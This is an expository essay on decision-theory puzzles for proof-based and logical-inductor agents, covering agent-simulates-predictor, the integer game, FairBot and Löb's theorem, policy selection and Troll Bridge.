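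A commenter on the post noted that in the second case, the player can't prove from her axioms that Omega's are consistent, so one could argue that she is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that she can prove that one-boxing would pay $0 and cannot prove that it would pay $1,000,000. A human player might trust Omega because of its record, but a player who acts only on proofs can't use a record as evidence.

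The contrast doesn't depend on the particular limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which one side has a halting oracle, an impossible device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and the other has an oracle one level stronger. Again, one side has better axioms and the other is better at deduction.

### The integer game

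Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which greater predictive power also leaves an agent with less money. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, and remembers only that UDT is supposed to be a very powerful predictor. He concludes that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. He is right, so he gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

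The agent calculates correctly. If the human has written 9, it can earn money only by writing 1. But because its best reply to any number n is 10 − n, the human can choose how to divide the $10. He stops at 9 because the agent would get nothing against a 10 whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein call his position an "epistemic high ground" or a "first mover advantage". In the earlier terms, he is the leader in a Stackelberg game because he can't see the agent's reply.

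The agent could instead write 9 if the human writes 1, and 10 otherwise. A human who knew this rule would write 1, and the agent would get $9. A human who knew only that the agent was a good predictor would still write 9, and both would get nothing. The value of the agent's strategy therefore depends on how much of it the human can work out, just as the value of one-boxing depends on whether the weak predictor can verify it.

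*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues about games in which players can pay to simulate one another. They found that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make the players worse off by allowing new threats.

### Whether such problems are fair

Agent simulates predictor is unfair by the definition used so far, because programs with the same strategy can earn different amounts. A LessWrong user asked whether it should count as unfair. The player's algorithm matters because the weak predictor, unlike Newcomb's, may mispredict a player whose algorithm is too complex. Yet the problem seems quite different from one that rewards alphabetical order.

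One reply questioned why anyone should define a class of fair problems that excludes agent simulates predictor, since a theory might handle that problem without doing worse elsewhere. Such classes help in proving theorems about particular theories, but they shouldn't become an excuse for failing to solve a problem.

The user who had asked the question suspected that doing well on this problem would mean doing badly on others. The reply was that someone could combine a theory that is good at problems like this with one that is good at the rest. A player using the combined theory would first work out which kind of problem they faced and then apply the appropriate part. This is a fair answer in principle, but working out the kind of problem takes computation. The weak predictor has to follow that computation too, or it won't know that the player has chosen to be predictable.

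The same discussion included a reply to Soares and Fallenstein's complaint that predictive power shouldn't harm an agent. According to the reply, such harm is a normal part of dealing with other agents, though it may be unfair. In some games, a player who becomes too rational gives the others a reason to get rid of her. This seems right for the integer game, where the human gains what the agent loses. It is less convincing for the boxes, because the predictor gains nothing by leaving one empty and the player could have had the million by running a simpler program.

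Another participant had already defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, covering single-player games, programs with a halting oracle and formulas in provability logic. The "agent simulates predictor" problem belongs to none of them, and the participant had found no similar class for ordinary programs with limited time.

The problem looks fairer as part of a long series. Suppose both sides have more computing time in each round and can work out what happened in all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from those rounds will eventually forecast any player who behaves consistently, whatever her code looks like. Programs C and D would then earn the same in later rounds, and only the strategy would matter. This doesn't help a player who faces the predictor only once, unless the predictor can learn about her by working through similar problems beforehand.

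### Stopping the proof search early

The obvious fix is for the player to decide before she works out the forecast. A comment under *Predictable Exploration*, a post about how agents can learn the effects of being predictable, examines this for players who search for proofs. Omega spends time T₁ looking for a proof that the player takes one box, using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The player reasons in PA and has much more time, T₂.

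If she stops at some time T₀ well before T₁, she can reason that taking one box now would leave a short proof for Omega to find, and so would earn her $1,000,000. She finds no proof of a higher payoff, so she takes one box. She doesn't need to know whether Omega's extra axiom is true.

But a player who always stops at T₀ will do badly on problems that require longer thought. Ideally, she would stop only after proving that stopping is worthwhile. She must finish this proof early enough for Omega to follow her reasoning, but only after searching long enough to check that Omega's limited search produces no false forecasts. Without that check, she can't rule out getting both prizes by thinking for longer. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any length of proof search would satisfy both conditions.

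The predictor that runs the player for N steps creates another difficulty, because its program must contain N. If N is a random number with no description shorter than its own binary digits, any proof that quotes the program is at least about log₂ N digits long. There are roughly N strings of that length, so a player who searches through possible proofs one by one will need more than N steps to find the proof that one-boxing pays. By then the predictor has assumed that she will take both boxes.

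This obstacle disappears if N is enormous but easy to define, such as a tall tower of powers of ten. The proof can then be short enough for her to find in time. She also has to know a limit on her own running time to prove that she will finish within N steps.

Bounded proof search works better when both sides have similar powers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if their limit on proof length is high enough. Newcomb's predictor behaves much like FairBot if it fills the box only after proving that the player will take just one.

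The reason is *Löb's theorem*. If PA proves that a statement would be true if PA could prove it, then PA proves the statement itself. Let the statement be "both copies cooperate". If a proof existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof exists. The version for FairBot also takes the proof's length into account, which is why k must be large enough.

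According to *Math for AI safety*, Duclaux and colleagues formalized proof-based games of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), all the proof-based programs in a matchup have the same limit k, whereas agent simulates predictor is difficult because the two sides have different limits.

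Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Each program has a small probability of acting without simulating, which keeps the simulations from continuing forever. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 programs. Some researchers consider this approach more robust than relying on Löb's theorem, but a weak predictor still needs enough time to run the chain.

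### Choosing a policy before thinking further

A player could instead decide early how to use what she will learn later. Abram Demski developed this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) using a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on whether statements are true. Unlike a player who accepts only what PA proves, a logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system of axioms because that system's results keep turning out to be right.

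Let n measure the total computing time available. The player chooses a policy at a much earlier time f(n), for which Demski suggests log n. Here a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an act. In agent simulates predictor, the order is:

| Computing time | What happens |
|---|---|
| f(n) | The player chooses a policy |
| g(n), later than f(n) | The predictor makes its forecast |
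| n, later still | The player can simulate the predictor, and her policy determines her act |

At f(n), the player doesn't yet know the forecast, so she can still treat it as depending on her policy. The predictor has time to repeat the calculation she used to choose, so it responds to the policy. If it puts an amount in the box proportional to its probability that she will one-box, her best policy is to always take one box. If it fills the box whenever that probability is at least 95%, she does slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, which earns her almost $1,000,050 on average.

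The player learns how well policies work by occasionally trying one at random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, random exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, so the agent can't learn from it how a predictor rewards predictable one-boxers. *Predictable Exploration* proposes exploring in a way that looks random to anyone with computing time f(n) but that anyone with more time can foresee. The player then learns what happens when others know her policy.

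The same method handles counterfactual mugging when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. The player chooses to pay if she can't yet compute the digit at f(n). If she chooses her policy earlier, she also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but she has less time to form sensible beliefs about anything else.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it provides no principled way to choose f. The player's beliefs are chaotic if she chooses too early, and she already knows the forecast if she chooses too late. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested checking for problems like these at the very beginning and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognize them.

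Richard Ngo asked whether it could help to add an intermediate stage, in which an early policy decides how a later stage will choose. Martín Soto replied that more stages would better protect the player from learning things too soon, but would leave more power with a very early stage that might make silly decisions. The player could know exactly which information to ignore only if she had already thought about it or was lucky in her initial beliefs. Soto concluded that the problem has no fully general solution, though some choices of f may work well for the problems people actually face.

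Choosing f carefully doesn't help with every problem. In *Troll Bridge*, a player gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where she is. If she crosses because she is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0. Suppose she could prove that crossing yields 0. She would then cross only when exploring, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield 0. She can prove this implication herself, so by Löb's theorem she can prove that crossing yields 0. She therefore stays and gets 5, although she could have crossed safely and got 10.

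A smaller f(n) only delays this. Her beliefs improve only if f keeps growing, so she eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. If the argument is right, this player fails to cross a safe bridge because of the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate.

The player could also learn from experience when to stop thinking. Over repeated rounds against a predictor that can simulate her only if her computation is small enough, she could discover that the box is full whenever she thinks briefly and takes one box. A player who expects only one round could practise on smaller problems of her own, and might notice that deciding early often gives a better result. She has to notice this while the predictor can still simulate her, because after that the best she can do is take both boxes.
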